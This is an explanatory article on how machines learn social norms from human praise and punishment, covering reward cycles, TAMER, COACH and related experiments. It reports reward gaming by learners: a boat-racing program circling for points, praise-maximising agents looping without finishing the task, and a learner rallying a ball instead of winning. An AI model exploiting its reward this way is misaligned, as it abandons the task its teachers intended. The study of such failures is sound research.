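# Teaching machines social norms through human reward and punishment in cooperative tasks

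## Learners, teachers, tasks and norms

Machines can learn how to behave from human approval and disapproval. A person watches a robot, a game-playing program or a language model act and signals whether an action was good or bad, and the machine adjusts its later behavior. Researchers have mostly used these signals to teach tasks, such as playing a video game or answering a question well. The signals can also teach social and ethical norms, such as waiting one's turn or leaving other people's belongings alone. A machine that works alongside others needs to learn both, because there are usually several ways to do a job and other people will tolerate only some of them.

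The machine is the learner, and the person who judges its behaviour is the teacher, though many experiments use a program instead of a person. The teacher can give evaluative feedback, which rates an action as good or bad, or an instruction, which specifies the action to take. With evaluative feedback, the learner must work out what would have been better.

*Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes an early trial in a text-based virtual world used for online chat. A software character started conversations and word games there, and in five months it received 3171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. Robot researchers then studied the teachers. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal) reports how untrained people taught a simulated robot, and the project behind that study, MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, later showed that a learner designed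 around people's teaching habits learns faster. Other groups built general methods, such as TAMER, which learns to predict the teacher's scores. Researchers next used human feedback to train large neural networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people choose between pairs of short video clips of a learner's behaviour, and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of a person's time. From 2019 researchers applied the same approach to language models, and OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one of several components of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

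### States, actions and rewards

Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In one example scenario, a delivery robot carrying a parcel down an office corridor reaches a door just as an employee is coming through.

The state, s, is the situation as the learner registers it: where the robot is, what it is carrying, and who is in the doorway. The action, a, is what the robot does next. It can push past the colleague, wait, or take a detour. The policy, π, is the learner's rule for choosing an action. The rule usually involves chance, so π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. A robot that waits nine times out of ten at this door has π(wait | s) = 0.9. After each action the learner receives a reward, a single number r = R(s, a), where R is the reward function.

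Some rewards come long after the choice that earned them. The robot may hand over its parcel a minute after it leaves the door. The learner therefore aims for the largest return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones scaled down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the reward for the present action counts. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for 0.9³, or about 73%, of its full value. With γ = 1, rewards count equally no matter how far away they are. Adding the probability that action a in state s leads to each possible next state completes a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of the field. Solving it means finding the policy with the highest expected return.

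Language models fit a simplified version of the scheme. In the usual set-up, as Lambert explains, the state is the user's prompt, the action is the entire answer, and the episode ends there, so there are no later rewards to discount and γ is 1. The reward comes from a reward model, a learned function that predicts how the teacher would judge the answer, because the environment provides no score. Models that use tools over many steps are closer to the robot in the corridor, because they take many actions before any reward arrives.

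### What a norm adds to a goal

A norm is a group's shared expectation about which actions are acceptable in a given situation. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a paper that draws on psychology, philosophy and robotics, sets two conditions: enough members of the community follow the rule, and they demand that others follow it too. Queueing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because nobody demands it of anyone else. Norms also depend on the setting. When the researchers asked people which rules applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the answers were specific to the scene.

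A task goal, by contrast, specifies which states are worth reaching but does not by itself rule out any way of reaching them. Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2019), in *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, give the example of stealing, which is unacceptable even though it can lead to a desirable state, such as having a million dollars. A safeguard that only excludes bad end states would not prevent the theft. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, describe a milder case that one research team has used repeatedly, a "public civility game" in which litter blocks the learner's way. The learner could clear the path by throwing the litter at the other players, but must instead go out of its way to put it in a bin.

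An action therefore needs two descriptions. Its effectiveness is how much it advances the task, leaving the norm aside. A permissible action is one that the group's norm allows, whether or not it helps. Alkoby and colleagues, whose STAR framework gives the teacher a separate input for each judgement, write effectiveness as a function Hₑ(s, a) that returns a number, and permissibility as a function Hₛ(s, a) that returns 1 for a permissible action and 0 for an unacceptable one. At the door, with illustrative numbers, the two functions look like this:

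| Action | Effectiveness | Permissible | Teacher's overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push past | 10 | No | 0 |
| Wait | 6 | Yes | 6 |
| Take a detour | 3 | Yes | 3 |

The last column is the teacher's overall opinion of each action. In this example it equals Hₑ × Hₛ, so an unacceptable action has a value of zero however quick it is, and a permissible one keeps its full effectiveness. A learner that maximises effectiveness pushes past the colleague, while one that maximises overall value waits. A robot that always took the detour would never offend anybody, but it would do its job less well than the teacher wants.

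The yes-or-no column simplifies norms, which range in strength from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". Alkoby and colleagues concede that killing someone is worse than stealing a dollar. They also assume that every situation offers at least one permissible action, which holds in the door scenario but not in a real moral dilemma.

### Why shared tasks need norms

When several agents share a task or a space, one agent's shortcut delays another. Pushing through the door saves the robot a few seconds, but it delays the colleague by a few seconds and may make them drop a cup of coffee. The effectiveness score of 10 doesn't account for either harm.

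Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, measured how well language models complete tasks and how often they do so without breaking social norms. They placed the models in small simulated communities of six to ten agents, in settings such as a café or a clothing shop. Each community had a hidden rule about, for example, which door to leave by or what shape the queue takes. If an agent broke the rule, a red cross marked it for everyone to see. After 200 steps in the community, each model faced new trials in which it could learn nothing further. The best model, Claude Opus 5, achieved 95.7% of its task goals but completed the whole task without a violation in only 55.3% of trials. The other agents took longer routes and earned less reward when the weaker models were present. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to broken norms, because the weaker models also collided with others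 more often and failed at much of the task itself.

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One learner received reward for the task alone. Another received extra reward for predictable outcomes, alignment with the other party's values and awareness of who held the advantage. The second learner performed about as well as a language model working from the same principles. The first did worse, so training on the task alone had not taught it the norms. However, the researchers wrote the extra rewards themselves, which they could do only because they already knew which norms they wanted and how to score them.

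### Why people teach norms by feedback

When a norm can be stated in a sentence, it makes sense to tell the learner what it is. Li and colleagues told another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the norms in their study, and its share of completed, violation-free trials rose from 44.0% to 90.7%. But those norms were short and invented by the researchers, and the norms people live by are harder to write down in full.

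*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing a reward function to drafting a contract. A promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Contracts have such gaps because nobody foresees every case, spelling out even the foreseeable ones takes effort, and some conditions can't be described clearly. Law and custom supply the missing terms in contracts between people, but a reward function has no such support. When OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, the program circled a set of targets collecting points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified reward is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

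People can often recognise a breach of manners even when they could not have written a rule against it. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for similar tasks, where a person can recognise good behaviour but may be unable to demonstrate it. Feedback can also change as norms change. Isbell and colleagues chose feedback over hand-written rules because they expected the rules to be inaccurate and soon out of date.

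*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* is more doubtful about learning from everyday approval. People seldom praise anyone for standing in line, and they express disapproval only after the learner has broken a norm or seen somebody else break one. The better a community keeps its norms, the fewer reprimands there are to learn from. The paper recommends building in a starting set of norms and refining it through instruction, observation and feedback. A teacher who agrees to judge every action, including ordinary ones, can make up for the shortage of praise. But if the learner practises among real people, its violations still affect them. Practice in simulation would avoid this, but building a simulated world rich enough to contain the norms may be as hard as writing the norms down.

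### The teacher problem

Standard reinforcement learning makes no allowance for a teacher who is wrong, because the reward defines the goal and a higher score always means the learner has done better. Alkoby and colleagues call this kind of reward "flawless" and human reward flawed. A person's signal is only evidence of what the person wants. It may come late or not at all, the teacher may press the wrong button, two teachers may disagree, and the learner's own behavior may influence the teacher's judgment.

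Let H(s, a) be the teacher's real judgement of action a in state s, and let h be the signal that reaches the learner. A designer who uses h as the reward R treats the signal and the judgement as the same thing. The designer could instead infer which H would make the observed signals likely. Christiano and colleagues took a modest step in that direction by assuming in their reward model a 10% chance that the person answers at random, however obvious the better clip is.

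Cobot's record shows that reading rewards literally can mislead. Its average reward fell over the five months, which would mean failure in an ordinary reinforcement-learning experiment. Yet its most devoted trainer, who gave feedback 594 times, clearly preferred "roll calls", a word game popular in that community, and Cobot learned to choose them for this person 99% of the time, against about 22% by chance. Isbell and colleagues note that standard methods assume "an automated and indefatigable reward source". They attribute the falling average partly to boredom, which they could not measure, and partly to a pattern they found in their logs, where users whose wishes Cobot had learned gave it less feedback of either kind.

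A reward model still has to estimate rewards where the teacher has given no feedback. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* reports that when people stopped giving feedback early in training, the model could overestimate the reward for unfamiliar situations, and one learner settled into knocking a ball back and forth instead of trying to win the point. Thomaz and colleagues set out to test whether people intend their signals as rewards in the technical sense.

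Norms add a second gap, between the teacher and the group. A teacher knows best what he or she wants from a delivery robot, but the norm belongs to everyone who uses the corridor, so a teacher can report a personal preference accurately and still misreport the norm. Alkoby and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that everyone on a team sees the norm the same way. In a real office, a colleague who dislikes sharing the corridor with robots may signal disapproval while the robot waits politely, and the robot has only that signal to learn from.

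## What people mean when they reward or punish a learner

Before choosing an algorithm, a designer has to decide how the learner should interpret the teacher's feedback. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) begins with a two-year-old who gets a hug and some candy for using the toilet for the first time. The child might treat the feedback as a quantity to maximise and conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy. The child might instead take the candy as the parents' message that using the toilet was the right action, and would then have no reason to seek more candy.

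### Two learners and their formulas

A reward-maximising learner puts the teacher's signal h where the reward r stood in the standard model. The value Q of an action is the feedback it brings now plus the discounted feedback still to come, assuming the learner acts as well as it can from then on:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = hₜ + max over π of E[γhₜ₊₁ + γ²hₜ₊₂ + … | sₜ, aₜ]

Here E stands for the expected value. In every state the learner picks the action with the highest Q.

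A message-reading learner, which Ho and colleagues call "action-signaling", assumes that the teacher has a target policy π* in mind. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which target would best explain the feedback so far:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(h₀ | s₀, a₀, π*) × P(h₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(π*) is how likely the learner thought that target before any feedback, and each later factor is the chance that a teacher with that target would have given that signal. The learner then adds up the probabilities of all the candidate policies that recommend each action, and takes the action with the most support:

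π(s) = the action a that maximises Σ P(a | π′, s) × P(π′ | history)

The sum runs over every candidate π′, and P(a | π′, s) is 1 if that candidate picks a in state s and 0 if it doesn't.

At the office door, the teacher may want the robot to push past, wait or take a detour. If each is equally likely at first, and the teacher praises the right action nine times in ten and a wrong one once in ten, a single "good" after the robot waits raises the probability that waiting is the target from one third to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 82%. A second "good" raises it to 98% and further praise barely changes it, whereas for a reward-maximising robot the tenth "good" is worth as much as the first.

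Both learners end up doing the same thing if a task consists of a single choice, as in the usual set-up where a language model gives a single answer. They behave differently when a learner takes many steps and can return to a state it has already visited.

### Positive reward cycles

Suppose a dog has to walk four steps to a house, and its owner gives +1 for each step forward and 0 for each step back. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight home earns

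1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44

Stepping forward and back forever earns a reward on every second step:

1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.6561 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

Even though the owner has praised only correct moves, a reward-maximising dog will never enter the house, because it can earn more by repeating a loop of actions outside. A loop that earns net praise without completing the task is called a positive reward cycle. The incentive to keep looping is strongest at the doorstep, where entering the house earns 1 and ends the walk, while backing off and coming forward again forever earns a discounted total of 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 4.74.

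The owner could easily remove the loop by rewarding only the last step, or by punishing each step back with anything worse than −0.71. The designer could also lower the discount factor to below about 0.62, at which point this dog goes in, but the dog would then give less weight to later rewards, a trade-off that belongs with the choice of algorithm. A dog that reads rewards as messages needs none of these fixes, because it takes each "good" as evidence about that one move.

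The same thing can happen with courtesy. A delivery robot that earns praise for waiting at the door to let a colleague through can keep rolling back down the corridor to wait for the next one instead of delivering its parcel.

### How people teach when they are free to choose

Researchers can use positive reward cycles to test how teachers think of feedback, because a teacher should avoid these cycles if they see feedback as an incentive but has no reason to if they see it as a message. The same four researchers first compared the two hypotheses in a 2015 conference paper, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, and the 2019 article extends that work to three sets of experiments.

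In the first experiment, people recruited online trained a "school" of 24 cartoon dogs to reach a house by a path without entering the garden. The yard had nine tiles. Each dog made one move, so every teacher rated every possible move once, on a slider from −1 (a mild electric shock) through scolding, nothing and praise to +1 (a few treats). Of the 39 teachers, 36 knowingly produced at least one positive reward cycle, a loop of moves that returns to its start with a net positive reward. Where a loop mixed praise with punishment, Ho and colleagues counted it only if that teacher had separately judged that a dog would like the mixture better than nothing. One six-step loop, which followed the path for three steps and returned to the start through the garden, earned +1.20 on average. Changing the slider's labels made no detectable difference. When the labels described only physical feedback,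 such as shocks and biscuits, 36 of 40 teachers produced a cycle, and when they described only scolding and praise, 35 of 40 did.

Perhaps people reward every step at first and stop once the dog has learned. To test this, the researchers scripted a single dog to improve whatever the teacher did, and then had it walk the six-step loop. After two perfect days, the loop still earned +0.67. In a longer version with seven perfect days, it earned +0.19, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Praise for the correct steps along the way had also declined, but only to an estimated 0.43, close to the slider's mark for "Good dog!". The objection therefore has some force for this loop. The researchers did not test the shorter loops up and down the path in that experiment, and continued praise could have kept the total reward for those positive.

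The third set used programs that actually learned from the feedback, with 180 teachers in each of three versions. Four of the six programs maximised reward, and two read the feedback as messages. The instructions promised a bonus that depended on how well the learner later did alone, so the teachers had a reason to adapt. All six programs learned to stay on the path, but only the message-readers came to complete the task consistently. The reward-maximisers tended to move about on the path collecting praise. Their teachers did not cut the praise for intermediate steps in response, and in two versions some of these learners received slightly more of it. The task was teachable, because simulated teachers who punished backward steps and saved their reward for the house succeeded with all six programs. People had less success with reward-maximisers that could plan ahead than with those that learned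 by trial and error.

When teaching norms, it matters which part of the lesson the learner picks up. The reward-maximisers stayed out of the garden but failed to go into the house, so they had learned the prohibition but not the goal.

Ho and colleagues take the teachers' persistence as a sign of a strong bias towards communication. It could also mean that the teachers never worked out why the dog was looping. They judged a dog's ability very accurately in the scripted experiments, but a teacher can see that a dog is failing without seeing that praise is the cause. *Grounding Insight* (2026), which proposes an emotion-like display of what a robot is learning, argues that most teachers can't see the real effect of their teaching signals. On either explanation, a designer can't rely on the teacher to notice a loop and repair it. The teachers were training virtual dogs and, in one version, a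 virtual four-year-old, and people may teach a robot differently.

Another reason to treat rewards as messages, separate from the problem of loops, is that the lesson can outlast the praise. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student graduates and the mentor stops reading the work, but the student goes on writing that way. A learner that had only been maximising praise would stop, just as an animal stops walking a path that no longer leads to honey. According to the article, people keep the habit because they take praise as information about an action's value, meaning the good it will lead to later. A robot's norms also have to last without praise, because it will spend most of its working life with no teacher watching.

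### Teachers who praise permissible places

Ho and colleagues sorted the 39 teachers from the first experiment by their patterns of feedback and found two large groups. Fifteen people taught much as the message account predicts, rewarding correct moves and punishing incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any move onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house, and punished moves onto garden tiles. Neither hypothesis had predicted this second pattern.

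When asked beforehand what the dog was to learn, 11 of the 16 teachers had mentioned reaching the house, so misunderstanding doesn't explain how they taught. The researchers suggest that these teachers meant to teach "stay on the path" first and the route later, or assumed the dog could already tell a path from a garden.

These 16 people were in effect reporting something close to permissibility, Hₛ, and leaving out effectiveness, so their feedback is useful for teaching a norm but poor for teaching a route. Two groups of almost equal size therefore used the same button to express different judgements. If a robot takes the detour and hears "good", the teacher may mean that the detour is allowed or that it is the best choice, and the robot can't tell which from the signal.

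A learner's prior assumptions can affect what it learns from rewards and punishments, and how quickly. One of the two message-reading programs assumed that every tile is good, bad or neutral in itself. It first treated path tiles as worth visiting for their own sake. In the two main versions with dogs, it eventually learned the full task, but more slowly than a program without that assumption.

### Feedback that depends on the learner's record

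Both formulas are incomplete because they assume that the teacher judges an action against a fixed standard, so that the same move in the same place should draw the same response. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested that assumption with another virtual dog. They told each teacher that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing certain cells. In the first two rounds, a bad dog walked straight through the forbidden cells, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route, and the researchers compared the feedback teachers gave for its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

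| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People rewarded or punished the same step depending on how the dog had behaved before. They rewarded it when it improved on earlier bad behaviour and punished it when it was a lapse from good behaviour. This is policy-dependent feedback, which judges an action against what the learner usually does.

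MacGlashan and colleagues model it with a standard quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the value the learner can expect in state s if it keeps acting as it usually does, so the advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than the learner's own average. In the earlier office door example, the overall values were 0 for pushing past, 6 for waiting and 3 for the detour. If we ignore anything that happens later, a robot that pushes past nine times in ten and otherwise waits has an average of 0.6, so the detour has an advantage of 3 − 0.6 = +2.4. A robot that waits nine times in ten and otherwise takes the detour has an average of 5.7, so the same detour has an advantage of 3 − 5.7 = −2.7.

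The formula also explains why praise fades. As a learner adopts an action, its average performance approaches the value of that action, and the advantage shrinks to zero. MacGlashan's group built a learning algorithm, COACH, on this idea. However, the advantage only roughly describes how people give feedback. A dog that was alright before and is alright again has neither improved nor slipped, so its step should score about zero. Yet it received the harshest average feedback of the three, although the difference from the "good" group was not statistically significant. The teachers in the 2019 experiments were also still praising correct steps after a week of perfect walks, when the advantage would have been zero. People seem to compare the learner with both its past and the target.

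Judging a learner against its own past behavior causes particular trouble when the lesson is a norm. A detour is permissible regardless of who takes it or how they behaved before. If the teacher frowns at a detour because this robot normally does better, a learner that equates disapproval with prohibition will conclude that detours are forbidden. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A robot that used to shove people and now only squeezes past them may be praised for improving and wrongly conclude that squeezing past is allowed.

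People can score equally good choices differently depending on what the learner chose before. Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, asked 243 people to guide a supposed partner, in fact a program, to one target among 64 objects that differed in six features, such as colour and shape. On the fourth turn, every learner chose an object with exactly two correct features, but these could be new or repeated from earlier turns. On a scale from −2 to 2, people gave an average of −0.27 to learners that kept the feature they had got right twice before, −0.93 to those that kept a feature they had got right only once, and −1.32 to those with two newly correct features. Praising the new discoveries would have conveyed more information. Sarin and Cushman conclude that teachers first secure what they and the learner already agree on, then build from there. A learner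 that took the scores at face value would infer that its new discoveries were wrong.

### What silence means

Often the teacher does nothing at all. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, argue that silence can carry as much information as praise, provided the learner knows the teacher's habits. Their model has three numbers. The teacher misjudges an action with probability ε, withholds praise from an action that seems right with probability μ₊, and withholds punishment from one that seems wrong with probability μ₋. The chance of silence is then

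after a right action: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

after a wrong action: εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

In the table below, ε is 0.1 and, for illustration, each teacher withholds a signal either 10% or 90% of the time. The teacher counts come from Loftin and colleagues' user studies.

| Teacher's habit | Teachers | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises and punishes | 93 | 10% | 10% |
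| Mostly praises | 125 | 18% | 82% |
| Mostly punishes | 6 | 82% | 18% |
| Rarely responds | 3 | 90% | 90% |

From a teacher who mostly praises, silence is strong evidence of a mistake. From one who mostly punishes it is equally strong evidence that all is well, and from the other two it is no evidence at all. (The counts add up to 227, more than the 169 people who took part, so some people probably appear more than once.)

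In the studies, people trained a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A learner that treated feedback as evidence and also interpreted silence reached a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for one that ignored silence and 19% for one that counted silence as a reward of zero. These gaps reflect both the benefit of interpreting silence and the benefit of treating feedback as evidence. A second study, with only amateur dog trainers, separates the two better. A version that inferred each teacher's feedback habits reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version that did not.

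The predominance of praise among these teachers may not carry over to norms, because they had volunteered to train something. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* points out that people in everyday life mostly use reprimands to enforce norms. This puts them in the group with only six teachers. A robot that learned in the laboratory to treat silence as criticism would treat every uneventful wait at the door in the corridor as an error.

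### Whether punishment works by cost or by message

*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments suggesting that the message account holds even for punishment, which looks like the hardest case because its purpose seems to be to hurt. People expected a harmless punishment that carried a clear message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations they preferred it. They looked for the message in a punishment, and they expected the offender to learn more when the message was easier to work out. These expectations about punishment can be wrong, but they are still the right evidence about what teachers mean by it, which is what a learner has to interpret.

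People still care somewhat about the penalty itself, as well as the message it sends. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* describes a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or exploit the other. Players who could tell an exploitative partner how they felt punished that partner less, but were far from giving up punishment. Ho and colleagues add that praise and punishment can't be arbitrary symbols. If they were, a teacher could just as well use shocks for "correct" and biscuits for "wrong", which hardly anyone would find natural.

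A learner who treats punishment as a message also has to consider who is punishing and why. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) gave 358 people stories about imaginary societies in which an authority catches someone doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing", and punishes it harshly, mildly or not at all. When the story described the authority as caring about justice, readers concluded from punishment that the act was wrong. When it described the authority as not particularly concerned with justice, that effect shrank by nearly half. Readers who already believed the act was harmless concluded instead that the authority was biased against the offender.

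A robot in a shared corridor faces the same problem as those readers. A scolding from someone who cares about how people treat each other there is evidence about the norm, but the same scolding from the colleague who dislikes robots is mostly evidence about that colleague. The message-reading formula has no term for the teacher's motives because it assumes a sincere teacher with one target policy. A designer would have to add those motives as another unknown.

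### How teachers decide what to signal

Nearly all these experiments gave people a scale or a pair of buttons and studied how they used it. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, instead asked people how they would help a robot learn. They showed 34 people six videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One robot was learning to clean a room without hitting the furniture, and the other to push a box of medication across a table. They asked the question after each video and used the 204 answers to build a framework called TOSS, for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies. A trigger is the behaviour that makes a teacher want to step in, the objective is what the teacher hopes to change, the signal is what the teacher does about it, and the strategy is the overall plan.

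Several of the categories match the earlier experiments. Some viewers judged a robot against its own past ("the robots aim has improved a lot") and others against the task ("it fails to even touch the box"). This supports the suspicion that people use both standards, and a learner would need to know which one a given "good" is based on. Some viewers deliberately chose to do nothing, and their reasons do not fit well with the model of silence above. One did nothing because they thought the robot should know the task by now, and another had run out of ideas.

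Evaluative feedback was one of five kinds of signal. Viewers also wanted to correct a movement, demonstrate the right one, or tell the robot facts, such as where the vases were. Some wanted to change the robot's surroundings or fit it with a better sensor. When an interface offers only "good" and "bad", a teacher may use them to try to convey a correction or a fact that they can't express. Designers therefore also have to decide how much an interface should let people say.

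Hilpert and colleagues chose videos over live teaching because they believe live teachers adjust their signals to compensate for a robot's flaws, which hides what they would naturally do. The 2019 experiments suggest otherwise, since teachers kept praising learners that exploited the praise. The TOSS study cannot settle the question because its participants only described how they would teach, and a single researcher did the main coding of their answers. Hilpert and colleagues call their results exploratory and want them tested with a robot that learns while people teach it.

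## Choosing how the learner turns feedback into behaviour

After deciding what the teacher's signals mean, a designer still needs an update rule, the formula by which each signal changes the learner's behaviour. TAMER fits a model of the teacher's scores and picks the action with the highest predicted score. COACH updates the policy directly after each signal, without such a model. In learning from comparisons, the teacher chooses between two behaviours, and the learner fits a reward model to these choices and uses it to train the policy. Each rule assumes something different about how people give feedback, and a teacher who doesn't fit the assumption can cause the learner to lose behaviour it was taught, without noticing.

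### TAMER: predicting the teacher's score

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, base TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) on the observation that a person watching an agent has usually already thought about the consequences of its actions. When the teacher approves of the robot stopping at the door, they have already considered the late parcel and the colleague's coffee. The learner can therefore treat the approval as a label on the action just taken, whereas with an ordinary reward that arrives late, it has to work out which earlier action deserves the credit. Learning from labelled examples is supervised learning, which is much easier than working out long-term value.

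The learner keeps a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the teacher's score for action a in state s. After each signal h it computes the error and adjusts the function's parameters, w, by a small step of size α:

error = h − Ĥ(s, a)

w ← w + α × error × ∇Ĥ(s, a)

∇Ĥ is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the prediction fastest. If the robot keeps one number per action, a predicted score of 2 for waiting, a signal of 4 and α = 0.25 give a new prediction of 2 + 0.25 × (4 − 2) = 2.5. The robot then takes the action with the highest prediction. In the original version, it skips the update when the teacher is silent, because the teacher may have stopped paying attention.

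TAMER's predictions only have to rank the actions in the same order as the teacher's real scores, which is one reason it can learn from few signals. In most tasks, TAMER also doesn't need to experiment deliberately. The teacher scolds a robot for pushing past until the robot's prediction for pushing drops below its prediction for another action, and then it tries that action. But the robot may never try an action the teacher hasn't thought of, such as the detour, if the teacher is content with waiting.

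Knox and Stone found that people could train TAMER learners to a good standard faster than conventional programs learned alone. The conventional programs did better in the long run, according to Poole and Lee's review of these methods, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021). Poole and Lee also describe Deep TAMER, which uses a neural network for the predictions and beat human experts at an Atari bowling game within 15 minutes of training.

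### How far ahead the learner should look

TAMER uses only the next score to choose an action, so its discount factor is 0. Other systems trained by people had also used low discount factors, such as 0.7 for Cobot, while 0.9 or more is usual with programmed rewards. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, set out to explain the pattern. The drawback of short-sightedness is that the teacher has to specify what to do in every place. A far-sighted learner could in principle work out where the goal is and find its own way there.

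To test this they built VI-TAMER. It predicts scores exactly as TAMER does, but treats the predictions as rewards and plans ahead with a standard method called value iteration:

V(s) ← max over a of [Ĥ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum is over every possible next state. The program applied the formula to every state about 40 times between moves, so its plan was close to the best one for the feedback so far. If the learner still failed, the cause was the quantity it was maximising.

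People recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. The researchers assigned them to discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1 and kept 42 sessions. Success fell as the discount factor rose, and was clearly lower at 0.9 and 1 than at 0. In 35 of the 42 sessions, or 83%, the teacher's feedback contained at least one positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that earns more praise than punishment. (The article's preview of the results gives 86.6%.) At every discount factor, the learners that never reached the water had received the highest ratios of praise to punishment.

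Some teachers seem to have noticed this problem. Unlike the teachers in Ho and colleagues' experiments, who kept praising, most teachers here punished more than they praised at discount factors of 0.99 and 1, and one reported that only the punishment key worked. But half of the teachers who mainly punished still left a positive reward cycle somewhere in the maze, so punishing more than praising isn't enough to remove the problem.

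Knox and Stone largely fixed this problem by making the task continuing. When the robot reached the water, the program put it back at the start and counted the praise from the next trip as part of the same future, so arriving no longer cut off the praise. The earlier dog example shows why this works. If each arrival returns the dog to the start, walking home repeatedly earns 1 on every step, worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, while pacing back and forth is still worth only 5.26.

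In 107 further sessions with the continuing task, success no longer fell as the discount factor rose, except at 1, which is unsuitable for a task without an end. Learners at 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. They also adapted best when the researchers blocked the best route two cells from the water. Among learners that had mastered the maze, 9 of 19 trained at 0.99 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at 0.7 or 0. This makes far-sighted learning attractive for norms that change, because a delivery robot that has learned its destination can obey a new "no entry" sign and still deliver its parcel.

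One limit of this repair matters particularly for norms. It worked in the maze because teachers praised steps all along the route, but a teacher of manners may praise only what happens at the door. If a delivery takes ten steps and includes one doorway, the robot earns one "good" every ten steps by delivering parcels and one every two steps by rolling back and waiting again. Sending it out with another parcel doesn't change those rates.

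A teacher who only reprimands creates the opposite incentive. When every step is punished and the task can end, a far-sighted learner does best by ending it quickly, even by failing. Knox and Stone therefore added a pit nearer than the water, and VI-TAMER again did much better with the continuing version. A robot that receives only complaints about its conduct in the corridor could similarly learn to abandon its deliveries.

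The maze was also small enough for the learner to re-plan everywhere at once. In large tasks, a learner mostly updates the places it can soon reach. Praise raises the value of those places, while places it has never considered keep their starting value of zero, so the learner stays near where it started. Learners that updated this way took 272 steps on average to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 with full planning. Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for practical use and left far-sighted learning in large tasks as a research problem.

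### When the teacher's standard moves

TAMER has a different weakness, which a low discount factor does not fix. It treats each signal as a measurement of a fixed quantity. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They taught it to stay still when it saw a ball, using a rapid burst of rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the model had learned to predict from the burst, so it acted as a punishment, lowering the model's estimate for staying still until driving forward had the higher estimate.

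People's scores drift in just this way when they judge the learner against its usual behaviour. In the doorway example, a teacher who scores by advantage takes the overall values of 0, 6 and 3 and subtracts the value of what the robot normally does:

| Action | Score while the robot always pushes past | Score while the robot always waits | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push past | 0 | −6 | −3 |
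| Wait | +6 | 0 | +3 |
| Take a detour | +3 | −3 | 0 |

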